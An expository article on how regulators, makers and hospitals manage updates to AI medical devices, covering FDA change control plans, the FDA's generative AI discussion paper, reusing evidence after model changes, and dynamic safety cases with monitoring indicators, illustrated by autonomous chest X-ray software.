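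The safe way to roll back this update is to send every image from the new detector to a radiologist. Reinstalling the previous version, as for most updates, would not help because nobody has shown that it works with the new detector either. To decide whether a rollback is necessary, radiologists re-read the first 3,000 images that the software clears. At the expected error rate, about four of these would be abnormal, so the plan might require automatic reporting to stop if they find ten.

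**Notice to users.** The maker adds the detector to the label and tells the radiology department what it tested and found. Referring doctors also need this information because they act on the radiology reports. The software could print its version number and the detector model on each report.

A plan like this speeds up routine changes, but its fixed criteria can block a worthwhile one. A plan that held every new IDx-DR camera to the original 85% sensitivity target would have excluded the handheld camera, which had 81.5% sensitivity but could find more disease overall by reaching more patients. A regulator would have to weigh the lower sensitivity against the wider reach in an ordinary application.

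### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) described research by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised plan. They called this a missed opportunity to improve devices and concluded that manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. Manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that the process itself is not the main obstacle.

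One likely reason is that a maker has to predict its changes in its first application, when it knows least about how hospitals will use the device. Another is that the FDA already lets makers document minor changes internally without a new application, so a plan does little for a company whose next few updates are all minor.

Public documents do not always describe these plans in full. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. For roughly one device in ten, then, a hospital could not learn from the public documents which changes the maker may make. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on principles for such plans, notes that the FDA recommends publishing the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will be informed.

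Among the plans with notification arrangements, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Slightly over half combined two or more methods. A revised label is a weak form of notice for autonomous software because the referring doctor may never have seen the original label.

The maker of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the scarring lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has updated it under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers had to keep each patient's data within a single set, so that nobody whose images were used in training also appeared in the final test. They also had to show that the update was not inferior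 to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

Comparing each update with both the original targets and the version it replaces guards against two problems. An update could meet the targets and still be worse than the previous version, if that version was well above them. And because "not inferior" means no worse by more than an agreed margin, small losses can add up. With a margin of one percentage point, five successive updates could all pass and together reduce sensitivity by almost five points. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. The original targets limit it by setting a fixed floor.

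### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked how this kind of oversight might work for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, posed 26 questions and was open for comment until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches the paper describes.

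The FDA usually tests a device on a representative sample of inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. Software that drafts a whole chest X-ray report, for example, has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, compared with two for software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices, to features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary.

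(It is unclear whether any generative device is already on the US market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised none, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a product with a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc as conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside, which may explain the difference.)

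The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The software may give general information, give information that directs someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act with full autonomy. Innolitics lists some of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on adjusting insulin carries a lot, although both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than autonomously starting an order for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

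A wrong "normal" report on a chest X-ray can have severe consequences, but the software's place on the other axis is harder to determine. The report is only information, yet it ends the radiologist's involvement, and no clinician supervises the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the two axes, objected that the FDA had given makers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It also worried that abrupt boundaries could lead makers to design products to fall just inside a category with lighter scrutiny. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how the axes relate to the existing device classes, or how much scrutiny each combination would bring.

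The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment of devices before they are sold, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarks, standard tests that the maker can run many times without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten areas they might cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user pushes beyond it, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Unnecessary escalation counts as an error, so a device that sent every patient to an emergency department would do badly.

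After good benchmark results, the maker would also have to confirm the device's performance in more realistic conditions, using one or more of five methods: tests on past patients' data, shadow deployment (in which the device runs in a working clinic but staff do not see its output), trials with actors as patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Riskier devices would need more demanding methods. The FDA would assess the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

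The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious objection is that makers should derive pass criteria from a device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. A managed path of change depends on pass criteria at every step, so this gap would affect each update as well as the first authorisation.

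After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. A fixed benchmark can't detect a change in the patients, so the maker would need the other two methods as well. Public benchmarks are also limited because, as the FDA acknowledges, a model may have seen the questions during training.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

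The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for stronger monitoring. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies build such devices and get them cleared, considers this the most important idea in the discussion paper. Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and the maker pays for it out of revenue.

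The exchange would expose some patients to more risk. If the maker of the chest X-ray software tests it on 100 abnormal images before sale instead of 400, and it misses two, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. With nine misses in 400, that upper limit would be about 4%. Across 100 hospitals with 1,000 abnormal X-rays a year each, the difference between those limits is nearly 3,000 missed findings a year. Across five hospitals it is about 140, and second readings could probably reveal the problem before the software had missed that many. The exchange therefore looks much better if the maker starts with a few hospitals and adds more only as the evidence improves.

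This approach also depends on getting reliable evidence after sale, which for autonomous X-ray software means paying for second readings. The devices that a regulator would most want to monitor closely are therefore among the most expensive to monitor. In shadow deployment, radiologists continue to report every image while the maker collects evidence from a working hospital. This avoids much of the risk but delays the savings that persuaded the hospital to buy the software.

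Lenz points out that the idea isn't new. In earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, the FDA said that data gathered after sale might allow it to authorise a device when questions about effectiveness remain. In her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Its reluctance is understandable. A maker has every reason to supply more evidence quickly when authorisation depends on it, but if the FDA authorises the device first and the evidence turns out badly, the agency has to withdraw a product that hospitals have come to rely on.

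The FDA may now be more willing to let companies gather evidence while their devices are in use. MedTech Dive describes a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The results could show whether companies deliver good data when they no longer need it to enter the market.

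Stronger monitoring has support outside the industry. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". Her comment also gives a reason not to relax testing before sale, since exchanging some of that testing for monitoring would rely on vendors to do something that some of them already neglect.

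Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible. The FDA asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that healthcare provider groups want developers to be responsible for these devices. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive she expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their devices.

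The law may need to change as well. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Lenz thinks some of the FDA's monitoring ideas may require new authority. She notes that the quality-system rule requires renewed verification when the design changes, whereas a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change.

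### How much old evidence survives an update

The main technical objection, which applies to every device with a change control plan, is that the original trial tested a version hospitals no longer use. The maker therefore needs a reason to think the trial's results still apply.

Engineers begin with change-impact analysis. They list the parts of the system the change affects, trace which claims in the safety argument depend on those parts, and decide which evidence they can keep and which they must replace. In conventional software this can save a lot of work. For example, if a programmer changes the module that prints reports and can show that it cannot affect image analysis, the old accuracy tests are still valid.

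A neural network has no such internal boundaries. Retraining adjusts many or all of its numerical weights together, so developers cannot show from the code that its answers for any group of patients have stayed the same. The amount of evidence a maker can keep therefore depends heavily on what it changes:

| Change to the X-ray software | Evidence the maker can keep | Evidence it needs again |
|---|---|---|
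| New conversion step for one detector, same model | Results for all other detectors | Accuracy on the new detector |
| New threshold, same model | The scores the model gave each test image | Accuracy at the new threshold; effects on workload |
| Model retrained on more images | Test images, correct answers, list of hazards | All accuracy results |
| Different underlying model | Test images, correct answers, part of the list of hazards | All accuracy results; a search for new kinds of error |

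In the second case, the maker can recalculate sensitivity and specificity from the stored scores, although it should confirm the results on new images if it used the old ones to choose the threshold. In the first case, the maker can preserve evidence by giving each detector its own conversion step. An update for one detector then leaves the software's output for the others exactly the same, which the maker can prove by comparing the outputs.

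When a change could affect any part of the software, engineers use regression testing, rerunning the old tests on the new version to check that what used to work still does. For AI software, they need to compare individual cases as well as averages. Suppose the old version missed 22 of 1,000 abnormal images and the new one misses 15. The new version may find 12 of the images that the old one missed and miss five that the old one found. Or it may find all 22 and miss 15 others. Sensitivity rises from 97.8% to 98.5% either way, but in the second case the old version found every image that the new one misses.

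New errors matter more if they fall in one group. Five new misses spread over many diseases might be acceptable in return for 12 new detections, but five among the eight collapsed lungs in the test set would be a reason to stop the release. Precautions that people have developed for the old errors also may not catch new ones. If radiologists know that the software misses nodules behind the heart, the hospital can send them the X-rays of patients at high risk of lung cancer, but it has no such precaution for a weakness that appeared last week.

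Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. If a maker tries 20 candidate versions on the same 400 abnormal images and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is due to luck. The maker can reduce this problem by keeping some images hidden from developers until the final test and by adding new images regularly, but both measures cost money.

The record of the old version still has some value, because engineers usually have good reasons to expect an update to be an improvement. Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao worked out how to take account of this in a 2020 paper, *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. They used Bayesian probability, in which evidence revises a degree of belief, to combine evidence about the old system with an assessor's confidence that the new one is better. Their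 approach is conservative because it uses the least favourable assumption wherever the assessor has stated no belief.

A simplified example shows the reasoning. After years of use, an assessor is 95% confident that the old X-ray software misses no more than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs. The assessor is also 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the least favourable case the two doubts, 5% and 10%, do not overlap. The assessor can then be only 85% confident that the new version misses no more than 1 in 1,000:

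> 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

More evidence about the old version can raise confidence in the new one to at most 90%. Even if the assessor were certain of the old version's miss rate, the 10% doubt about the update would remain. A very good record may even increase that doubt, because an update can improve a nearly perfect system only slightly but could make it much worse.

Tests of the new version can reduce the doubt. Suppose the assessor now wants to be 95% confident of a weaker claim, that the new version misses no more than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs. If it finds all *n* collapsed lungs in a fresh test, confidence in this claim is at least

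> 0.85 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.85 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.99ⁿ)

The assessor reaches 95% confidence after 134 cases without a miss. A conventional calculation that ignored the old version would require 299, so the old evidence has cut the testing by more than half. If confidence from the old record and the update together were only 50%, the same formula would require 326 cases, more than if the old record were ignored.

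The result depends heavily on the 90% figure, which is a judgement about the engineers' work. A maker could base it on its past updates. If 18 of the last 20 proved at least as good as the versions they replaced, 90% is a fair starting point for a similar update, though not for a completely new model. The formula also assumes a test with no misses. That is realistic for a rare and obvious finding, but in the pooled studies this type of software missed about 2% of abnormal images overall.

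### When another company changes the model

These methods assume that the maker knows when its software changes. Many generative devices depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and often runs on its own servers. That company may update the model for all its customers at once, for reasons unrelated to medicine. If the X-ray software used such a model to draft its reports, its behaviour could change suddenly even though neither the maker nor the hospital had altered it.

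The maker often knows little about the model. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, one of the FDA's concerns is that limited access to information about architecture, training methods and data can make it hard for device makers to ensure quality. Impact analysis is then almost impossible, because the maker cannot trace the effects of a change that nobody has described to it.

The FDA asks in its discussion paper how makers should detect and respond to these updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this. A contract could require the model's developer to give notice of changes and to keep the authorised version available for a set period. This would give the maker time to test the replacement, but hospitals may use a device longer than the developer is willing to keep the old model running.

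Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of tests every night as a technical control. Such tests can only check whether the software has changed, which is what the maker of a device built on someone else's model needs to know. Suppose the maker stores 500 X-rays with the software's earlier outputs, and random variation normally changes one or two outputs from night to night. If 15 change, the model has probably changed. The test would most likely miss a change that affects only 1 image in 2,000, so a normal result does not prove that the model is the same.

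The FDA has also suggested that foundation-model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models for device makers to cite in their applications. Innolitics reports that a file might include commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still be responsible for showing that its own device was safe and effective. The FDA has asked what would make the scheme useful, given that developers may have little incentive to disclose this information.

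A change control plan could cover some of these updates. The maker could commit to repeating all its benchmarks on each new version of the foundation model, and to using that version only if the device passes. But the plan's description of modifications would be vague, because the maker can't know what the next version will change. Digital Health Insights lists, among the open questions, what should happen when makers can't fully specify modifications in advance. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering responses that range from a record in the maker's quality system to authorisation before the change takes effect. Requiring authorisation first works only if the maker can refuse the update, or can stop automatic reporting and send every X-ray to a radiologist until the FDA has decided.

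## The case for a safety case tested against operating data

A maker can pass every test in its change control plan and report steady accuracy even after its reasons for thinking the device safe have stopped being true. Advocates of the dynamic safety case therefore want makers to check the whole safety argument against operating data and revise it when any part fails. A sensitivity figure supports only one step in the argument that the chest X-ray software is safe. Other steps concern which patients the hospital sends, which version of the software it runs and what doctors do after a normal report.

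These other steps are often easier to check than accuracy, because many of them don't require waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The hospital's computers usually record which detector took an image, which version of the software read it and which ward sent the patient. If one of these has changed, the hospital can act before enough patients are harmed to affect the accuracy figures.

A written argument also helps the maker decide how to respond to an alarm. If the maker has linked each measurement to a claim, it can tell from the alarm which part of the argument to re-examine and which evidence it can probably keep.

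### Safety cases for medical devices

The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. Reports to the FDA described software errors, confusing controls, failed batteries and failed alarms, and the agency concluded that better design and testing could have prevented many injuries. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) asks makers to present the evidence in their 510(k) applications as a safety case. The maker argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: errors in delivery, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury. For example, if a nurse hangs a pump far above the patient, the drug may flow in too fast. The maker might claim that a valve prevents this and cite a test of the valve at the greatest likely height. A separate argument should show that the list of hazards is complete.

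The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but it already includes the idea of testing a safety argument against experience. It advises makers to maintain and refine the safety case throughout the pump's life, and FDA reviewers use data from pumps on the market to check whether the arguments are valid. Repeated reports of drugs flowing too fast, for instance, would cast doubt on the claim about the valve.

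AAMI, a US association that writes standards for medical technology, offers more detailed guidance in its technical report TIR38. The report covers medical devices in general, including existing products that have no safety case yet, and discusses how to challenge and maintain a case.

ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) extends the approach to hospitals. This voluntary technical specification, ISO/TS 81001-2-1, describes how a maker can write a safety case for its product and pass it to a hospital, which then builds on it to cover its own network, staff and ways of working. The arrangement suits the chest X-ray software well because the maker can show that the software finds nodules, but only the hospital can show that its doctors still order CT scans when they should. ISO describes the case as a "living artefact" that the maker can keep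 updating during design, production and operation. It also says the cost of a case must be in balance with its benefits.

The term "dynamic safety case" comes from research on aviation and autonomous systems. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli, which suggested connecting safety monitoring to specific changes in the argument. Researchers have since worked on how to choose what to monitor, how to turn the readings into estimates of risk, and how to automate the upkeep. UL 4600, the voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles, adopted part of the approach by calling for makers to provide indicators tied to claims.

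### How to decide what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, at the University of York, criticise the usual ways of choosing monitors. Engineers often rely on their own judgement, or monitor whatever data the system happens to produce. The York method instead derives the monitors from the safety case, in five steps:

1. Take one element of the safety case, such as a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence.
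2. Ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it, and write the answer as a statement that would then be true. The researchers call this a challenge claim.
3. Identify the counter-evidence that would show the challenge claim to be true.
4. Define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger at which it counts as counter-evidence.
5. When a trigger goes off, assess which parts of the safety case it affects. Then either document a rebuttal or take action.

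One claim in their self-driving car example is that the test vehicle adequately represents the vehicles on the road. The challenge to this claim is that someone has changed those vehicles since the tests, and a report of such a change would be counter-evidence. The company therefore monitors physical changes, such as new sensors or processors, and each notice of a change triggers a check of whether it could affect the software. A form that a mechanic fills in after replacing a camera would count as a monitor, since monitors need not be electronic.

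The trigger for missed pedestrians is a miss rate 10% higher than in the tests. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose this margin because the imagined car had performed comfortably better in testing than its safety requirement demanded. Suppose the requirement allows five misses per 1,000 miles and the tests found four. The trigger would be reached at 4.4 misses, while the car still met the requirement, so the company would have time to investigate before the car became unacceptably dangerous.

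When that happens, the company looks beyond the single claim. A high miss rate might mean the tests were poor, the roads differ from those the company expected, or the trigger was wrong. The problem might affect the whole fleet or only one region. If another sensor reliably finds the pedestrians the camera misses, the company may be able to argue that the overall risk is still acceptable, and it records that rebuttal in the safety case. Otherwise it might lower the cars' speed limit, keep them out of certain places or, in an extreme case, ground them. The safety case must state any such restriction at the top until the company fixes the problem.

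The method also gives the company a way to justify that it has enough monitors. An assessor can check which monitor would show that a given claim had failed, and which claim a given monitor protects. This is a better justification than some engineers having found a list of monitors reasonable. The method can't guarantee completeness, though, because a hazard that nobody thought of has no claim and therefore no monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend regular reviews of the safety case to add missing monitors. Their example car is simplified and imaginary, and they left the effectiveness of the resulting monitors in operation to later work.

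### Part of a safety case for the chest X-ray software

In Denney and Pai's definition, a safety performance indicator has three parts. The metric is the quantity to measure, the threshold is the value it should or should not reach, and the exposure is the period or number of events over which to count. "No more than two failures in ten landings" contains all three. In practice, an indicator also needs a response agreed in advance and a named person with the authority to carry it out.

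The central claim for the chest X-ray software is that its "normal" reports carry no more risk than a competent radiologist's. The table divides this claim into three narrower ones, with illustrative numbers for a hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1,000 of them abnormal.

| Claim | Main assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses no more abnormal images than a competent radiologist would | Patients and their illnesses resemble those in the tests | Abnormal images that radiologists find when they re-read cleared ones | 10 among the latest 3,000 re-read | Stop automatic reporting and look for the cause |
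| The software receives only the kinds of image on which the maker tested it | Staff follow the referral rules | Images of patients who had chest surgery in the previous 30 days | More than 5 in a month | Send these patients' images to a radiologist; re-read any that the software cleared |
| A "normal" report does not stop doctors from investigating worrying symptoms | Doctors know what a chest X-ray can miss | Smokers with a cough and weight loss who have a CT scan within six weeks of a normal report | Below 50% of the latest 200 (60% before the software arrived) | Reword the report, contact the doctors, and have a radiologist review these patients until the share recovers |

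This table has gaps under the York test of sufficiency. The safety case also assumes that the images come from listed detectors and that the hospital runs the approved version with the approved threshold. A change in either could reduce accuracy. Re-reading might eventually reveal the change, but radiologists who re-read 500 images a month would need six months to complete a full set of 3,000. The maker should therefore add two indicators that the hospital can check automatically for every image, one for the detector and one for the version. A single violation of either would stop automatic reporting for the images concerned. Prevalence needs no separate indicator here, because if a larger share of patients are ill, radiologists will find more abnormal images among the cleared ones.

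Suppose the hospital's surgical ward starts sending the software 400 X-rays a year of patients who have just had chest operations. Sixty of these images show a complication, such as a collapsed lung. The software flags 300 of the 400 and clears the other 100, including 12 of the 60 that show a complication. Elsewhere in the hospital, it still misses 22 of 1,000 abnormal images.

The software is missing one in five of the surgical patients' complications, and about one in eight of the "normal" reports it gives for them is wrong. Yet its overall accuracy still looks good, with sensitivity down only from 97.8% to 96.8%. For every 3,000 cleared images that radiologists re-read, they can expect to find five or six abnormal ones instead of about four, so the count will usually stay below the indicator's threshold of ten.

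The indicator for surgical patients trips when the sixth of these images arrives, probably within a week. By then the software has cleared one or two of them. The hospital immediately sends all such images to a radiologist, and radiologists re-read the cleared ones. The maker and the hospital then review the safety case and find that they can no longer support its central claim for surgical patients. The evidence for other patients is unaffected, so automatic reporting can continue for them. The maker and the hospital might have a good rebuttal to the alarm, for example if all six patients had received pacemakers and the maker had tested the software on enough patients like them. Otherwise, the hospital has to change its referral rules or the maker has to test the software on surgical patients.

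The alarm also shows that the safety case lacks a claim that the software remains safe outside its defined operating context. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a separate argument for this claim for autonomous systems. The maker would have to show that the software refers unfamiliar kinds of image to a radiologist, and the 100 cleared surgical images are evidence that it does not.

The indicator for CT scans could trip without any change in accuracy. For example, 600 smokers a year might have worrying symptoms and a normal X-ray, and 3% of them might have a cancer that the X-ray cannot show. If the share who have a CT scan fell from 60% to 40%, doctors would miss three or four more cancers a year.

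### From a tripped indicator to an estimate of risk

An indicator shows that a claim may have failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, want to measure that increase in danger. They are concerned about "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safety measures to get more work done. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk.

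The method's worked example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line. If the network goes wrong, for instance because the markings are hard to see, another part of the system should disengage it. In 32 imagined flight tests, this protection works 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 75%. Operators then let the aircraft stray further before the protection acts, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. In the next 10 taxi operations, the protection fails four times by its original standard, twice as many as the indicator allows.

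Denney and Pai combine the old and new results using Bayesian probability. The new estimate of reliability is

> (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

The estimated probability of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. With both figures in a model of how accidents happen, the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, a risk ratio of 1.49. The accident stays in the same "low" category on the five-by-five grid that aviation uses to classify risks, so an operator that watched only the category would see no change. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the original, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

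All of these numbers are invented for illustration. Denney and Pai have built a prototype tool that imports data and displays the indicators, but they did not test the method on aircraft in service. The results can also depend heavily on which operations count as successes. Denney and Pai count the six taxi operations without a failure as successes for the protection. But they assume that the markings were obscured only on the four occasions when the protection failed, so it seems not to have been needed on the other six. Without those six, its estimated reliability would be 67%, and the risk ratio would be about 1.7.

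Another weakness of Bayesian updating as an alarm is that a long record outweighs recent failures. If the aircraft had passed 2,400 of 3,200 tests instead of 24 of 32, four failures in ten operations would have lowered the estimate only from 75% to 74.95%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses this for leading indicators, which track conditions that tend to come before harm. When recent readings cross the threshold, the method immediately treats the claim as refuted instead of slightly lowering confidence in it.

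That rule is cautious, but it loses some of the detail that Denney and Pai wanted. *CUBICS* (2026) argues that most runtime monitors report only whether the system has broken a limit, without any measure of confidence in its failure rate. It adds that there may be uncertainty about the system's current conditions, such as whether it is raining. The X-ray software has a similar problem if a patient had surgery at another hospital, since the local records may not show it. A sensible compromise would be to start the response as soon as an indicator trips, and to use the risk estimate to decide how far the response should go.

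### Tools for keeping the argument up to date

A safety case can depend on hundreds of documents and test results, and any change to the system may make some of them outdated. Several groups have built software to find and redo the affected parts.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety argument for a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. The main safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving. The researchers wrote the argument as a set of logical rules. Under one rule, the system is safe if its requirements, its components and the complete system each pass their checks. The Evidential Tool Bus then runs the tools that supply the evidence and records which claims depend on which results.

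When an engineer changes the requirements, the software rechecks the four claims that depend on them directly. It also identifies five claims that the change might affect indirectly, and rechecks those only if the earlier results have changed. This could save a lot of work on a large safety case. Sorokin and colleagues used the design of a real industrial parking system, but they describe their experience as preliminary. They connected only one testing tool, which searches in simulation for situations where the car fails. They also had to write the rules by hand, and they did not establish how strongly the test results supported each claim. The software can confirm that a test has produced a report, but a person still has to judge whether the reported results are good.

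In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, as evidence. Software checks every state that a model of a system can reach, whereas testing covers only some of them. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down if the radiation passes one limit and stops if it passes a higher one. The model of the robot's safety controller had 209 states, and the check proved that it could never get stuck and would always respond to the same events in the same way. A second program calculated probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties to check, a plug-in re-runs this second program and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument.

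The nuclear robot was an illustrative scenario, and the researchers built only the part of their framework that applies before deployment. They left the monitors that would reopen a claim during operation for later work. A proof about a model also depends on assumptions about the real machine. If a radiation sensor reads too low, the robot may fail to slow down even though the proof is correct. For the X-ray software, a maker could use this kind of proof to show that no image from an unlisted detector ever gets an automatic report, but not to show that the software recognises tumours, because nobody can define mathematically what every tumour looks like.

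Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, link a safety case to the engineering models behind it, so that a change in a model shows which claims need review. They apply their tools in a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle. They also describe a prototype that evaluates a safety case using operating data.

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, covered the human side of change in a set of templates for the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) divide the claim that an autonomous vehicle will stay safe as it changes into three parts: that the people responsible have agreed on suitable changes, that they will make and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has adequate procedures for handling change. The last part matters because changes happen on different timescales. A component may fail today, a security update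 may be due next month, and the law may change in two years.

For each part, the consultants list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold, and suggest answers. One defeater is that engineers may struggle to trace a change in a machine-learning component back to a requirement. The consultants suggest more testing, including repeating old tests to check that performance has not fallen. Another defeater is that nobody has practical ways to control changes to machine learning. For this, they recommend releasing the update to a few vehicles first. They add that leaving a system alone may be riskier than updating it, so the safety case should consider both options. Adelard offered the templates as a starting point for discussion and did not report using them on a deployed system.

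### Bias and upkeep

Critics have long worried that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

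The York method and Adelard's defeaters partly answer this criticism by requiring engineers to look for ways the argument could fail. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a possible source of doubt about a safety case, and held two workshops where outside experts helped them look for defeaters. Operating data also help, because a threshold set in advance is harder to explain away than a general impression that things are going well.

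But bias can return when people decide how to respond to an alarm. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow a company to rebut an alarm by arguing that no significant incidents have occurred, or that the conditions were unusual and unlikely to recur. The absence of incidents could be a reasonable rebuttal for a car, because people notice collisions, but it would be a poor one for the X-ray software, because missed tumours seldom lead to incident reports. A company that could approve its own rebuttals might explain away every alarm. It would be safer for someone outside the company to approve them, or at least for the regulator to see how many alarms the company has rebutted and why.

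Safety cases also take a lot of work to maintain. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, mention a preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages. People mostly write such documents by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that reports similar problems and also finds that engineers tend to be too pessimistic about the effects of a change, so they redo more work than they need to. Operating data could add to this work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that a dynamic safety case may receive more evidence than people can handle, and that the tools and common standards for automating the work are still missing.

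If 100 hospitals each check five indicators for the X-ray software every month, its maker receives 6,000 readings a year. If 1% of the readings are false alarms, the maker has 60 to assess. At two working days each, this would take roughly half of one person's working time, not counting the time of hospital staff. A company supplying 100 hospitals could afford this. A company supplying five would have only three false alarms a year, but it would still have to write the safety case and set up the indicators.

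Supporters can reply that much of this work is unavoidable. A maker that measures only accuracy still has to find out why accuracy fell, and may start each investigation from scratch if it has no written argument. If the device has a narrow use, the maker can keep the safety case short. The claims in the table above fit on a page, though the evidence for them would take more space.

### Invented numbers and missing evidence

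Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the whole argument from confidence in its parts, but the inputs are often guesses. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and experts are 99% confident in each. They can be 99% confident that all ten are true if their doubts about the claims overlap completely, but only 90% confident if the doubts never overlap. The experts probably don't know how much their doubts overlap, so the same opinions could give a 1% or a 10% chance that at least one claim is false.

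Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed methods of this kind in 2017. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and that their inventors had usually supported them with an illustrative example rather than a controlled test. Bloomfield and colleagues also regard calculating confidence as a research topic, and expect that people will often have to judge in words whether the remaining doubts matter. Denney and Pai accept that concerns about attaching probabilities to rare accidents are legitimate. They suggest that comparing today's risk with the original estimate partly avoids the problem, because an error that affects both figures equally cancels out. An error would not cancel out if it arose because the model omitted a cause of accidents that has since become more common.

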